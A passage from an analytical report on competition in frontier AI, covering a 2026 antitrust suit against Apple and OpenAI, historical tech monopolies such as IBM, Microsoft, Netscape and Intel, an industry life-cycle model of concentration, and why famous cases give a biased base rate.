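- **September 2026.** The plaintiffs dropped their claims against Apple and kept those against OpenAI (Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026)). Pittman later ruled that OpenAI could not see the confidential settlement with Apple, because it was not relevant to the remaining claims, as Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports.

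Pittman had put the case on a four-week trial docket starting on 19 October 2026, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements* (2025).

The Meta ruling would help OpenAI argue that its market also includes search engines, which now answer many questions with AI. OpenAI's share of that larger market would be much smaller. But Boasberg measured time spent, which would hurt OpenAI because ChatGPT's share is highest on a similar measure, sessions.

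The plaintiffs also want damages, for which the relevant time is when the harm occurred. So a fall in ChatGPT's share since 2025 would not necessarily defeat the claim, but that fall and Grok's 15% of the app market would make it harder to argue that barriers to entry are high.

The Digital Markets Act lets European regulators set rules in advance for very large platforms, so they would not need to prove a monopoly to act on similar conduct. The act covers virtual assistants, but Constantin (2026), in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims*, notes that the European Commission has never designated one under it. In April, the Commission found the act well suited to AI and saw no need to change it.

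### What kept or ended earlier leads

**Microsoft and Netscape.** *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025) notes that Windows reached about 90% of the market for personal computer operating systems roughly a decade after such systems appeared. Developers wrote programs for Windows because most users had it, and users bought it because it ran the most programs. Netscape's browser had about 80% of use in 1996 but no such protection. Microsoft gave away its browser with Windows and pressed computer makers not to promote Netscape's. By the end of the decade, Microsoft's browser, which had also improved a lot, was ahead. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly.

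Around 1970, IBM had about 70% of the market for mainframes, the large computers that companies used for their records. Customers stayed because their software would not run on most rivals' machines. The US government sued in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982. By then IBM had launched its personal computer with an operating system from Microsoft and a processor from Intel. Other manufacturers could buy the same parts, so IBM lost control of the personal computer market, which grew faster than the mainframe market it still led.

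**Intel.** Intel dominated PC processors for decades because Windows programs ran only on chips that used its design, and few companies had the right to make such chips. The European Commission fined it €1.06 billion in 2009 over payments to computer makers, though EU courts later annulled the finding on rebates. Intel lost ground when phones adopted a different chip design, AI developers bought Nvidia's processors, and delays in its factories helped its rival AMD.

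IBM, Microsoft and Intel were protected because their customers' software would not run on rivals' products, while Netscape's users could replace their browser in minutes. AI developers are closer to Netscape's position, since customers give models instructions in ordinary language that also works with rivals' models. Anthropic also depends on cloud companies that sell competing models, much as Netscape depended on Windows. Agents built into customers' systems could make Anthropic harder to replace, as IBM was.

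Intel and IBM also show that a company can keep most of an old market and still lose importance. If AI use moved from chatbots to agents or something else, ChatGPT could remain the leading chatbot while chatbots mattered much less.

### From many companies to a few

Beraja and Buera's economic model describes how an industry goes from many companies to a few. Small companies enter with a new technology, and each has some chance every year of an innovation that lets it produce at scale. As some succeed, others start to leave the industry, and eventually only large companies remain.

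The number left depends on whether trying is still worth the cost. In the extreme case, small companies earn nothing until they innovate, and another one enters only if:

yearly chance of success × value of becoming one more large company > yearly cost of trying

Suppose trying to become a large company costs $2 billion a year and has a 10% chance of success. If being the third large company is worth $30 billion, the expected gain is $3 billion, more than the cost, so companies keep trying. If being the fourth is worth only $15 billion, the expected gain is $1.5 billion, so they stop and the industry settles at three.

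This process therefore normally leads to concentration but not monopoly. In the model, a monopoly forms when the first large company can cheaply drive out smaller ones, for example by selling at a loss or raising its rivals' costs.

Beraja and Buera compared the model with data on venture-backed US companies in 155 digital and AI industries. In almost all of them, the number of active companies had peaked only in recent years, so most of the shakeout is still to come. In the US car industry, companies entered for about two decades before the shakeout, and the industry was concentrated by around the Second World War.

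Beraja and Buera also compared large and small companies. In the median digital or AI industry, a company at the 90th percentile of size was about 40 times as large as one at the 10th percentile. The ratio for car makers was 33 when their number peaked. In the model, large differences in size mean companies compete mainly to win the market later, not for today's sales. They conclude that governments can wait and step in only if an industry becomes too concentrated, provided companies believe the governments will step in.

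This advice fits frontier AI less well than the data suggest. Beraja and Buera measure AI companies by staff, and their top category, 251 to 10,000 employees, would include both a 300-person start-up and Anthropic, which has 5,300. Their model also treats companies as either small or large, so it can't represent a leader that uses its best AI to pull further ahead. Waiting also works only if governments can then act quickly. The government's case against Google is still on appeal after six years, and Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US agencies have failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies.

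Frontier AI resembles the early part of the life cycle because it has many new developers and heavy losses. A shakeout would fit the life-cycle model, but it would not show that one company was about to take the whole market.

### How far AI resembles search

Search is the closest comparison, because Google's case is recent, the evidence is detailed and the same company competes in both markets.

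| Feature | Search | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Paid or built-in defaults | Central to Google's monopoly | Matter for consumer assistants, little for business APIs |
| Users' data improve the product | Strongly, according to Mehta | Weaker for chats, possibly stronger for agents |
| Price to the user | Free, so rivals can't undercut it | Businesses pay for each token and compare prices |
| Using several suppliers | Possible, but most people keep the default | At least half of the US businesses in Ramp's data that pay Anthropic or OpenAI pay both |
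| New competitors | None had taken share by 2025 | Several reached the frontier between 2023 and 2026 |

The similarities are strongest for consumer assistants, because phone defaults could give ChatGPT or Gemini the kind of protection that Google had in search.

The last row of the table compares a mature market with a young one, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Search also had many competitors at first. Beraja and Buera mention Yahoo! and AltaVista, which appeared in the mid-1990s, before Google became the most popular search engine in the early 2000s. In 1999, search had new entrants and changing leaders, as AI does today, but within a few years a single company dominated the market.

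### Why famous cases don't give a base rate

Five of the six leaders in this section (IBM in mainframes, Windows, Netscape, Intel, Google in search and Facebook) stayed first for at least ten years. That is 83%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to almost 100%, too wide for a useful estimate of how likely an AI leader is to last.

Even that range overstates how well the method works, because the sample is biased toward leads that lasted. People remember IBM and Google because their leads lasted, and governments sue companies that have been dominant for years. Suppose 100 markets each have an early leader, and ten of those leaders stay ahead for a decade. If all ten become famous but only two of the other 90 do, then 83% of the famous leaders (ten of 12) stayed ahead for a decade, compared with 10% of all the leaders.

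The six cases also influenced each other, so they provide less evidence than six independent cases would. Microsoft was under court supervision while Google was growing, which may have made it harder for Microsoft to do to Google what it had done to Netscape. The California Lawyers Association notes that the Microsoft rulings later heavily influenced Mehta's decisions against Google.

A better base rate would need a list of markets chosen by a fixed rule before anyone looked at what happened to their leaders. For each market, an analyst would record which company led three years after the first successful product and whether it still led ten years later. Beraja and Buera's 155 industries come close, because they weren't selected for having famous companies. But most of them are too young to show which leaders will last.
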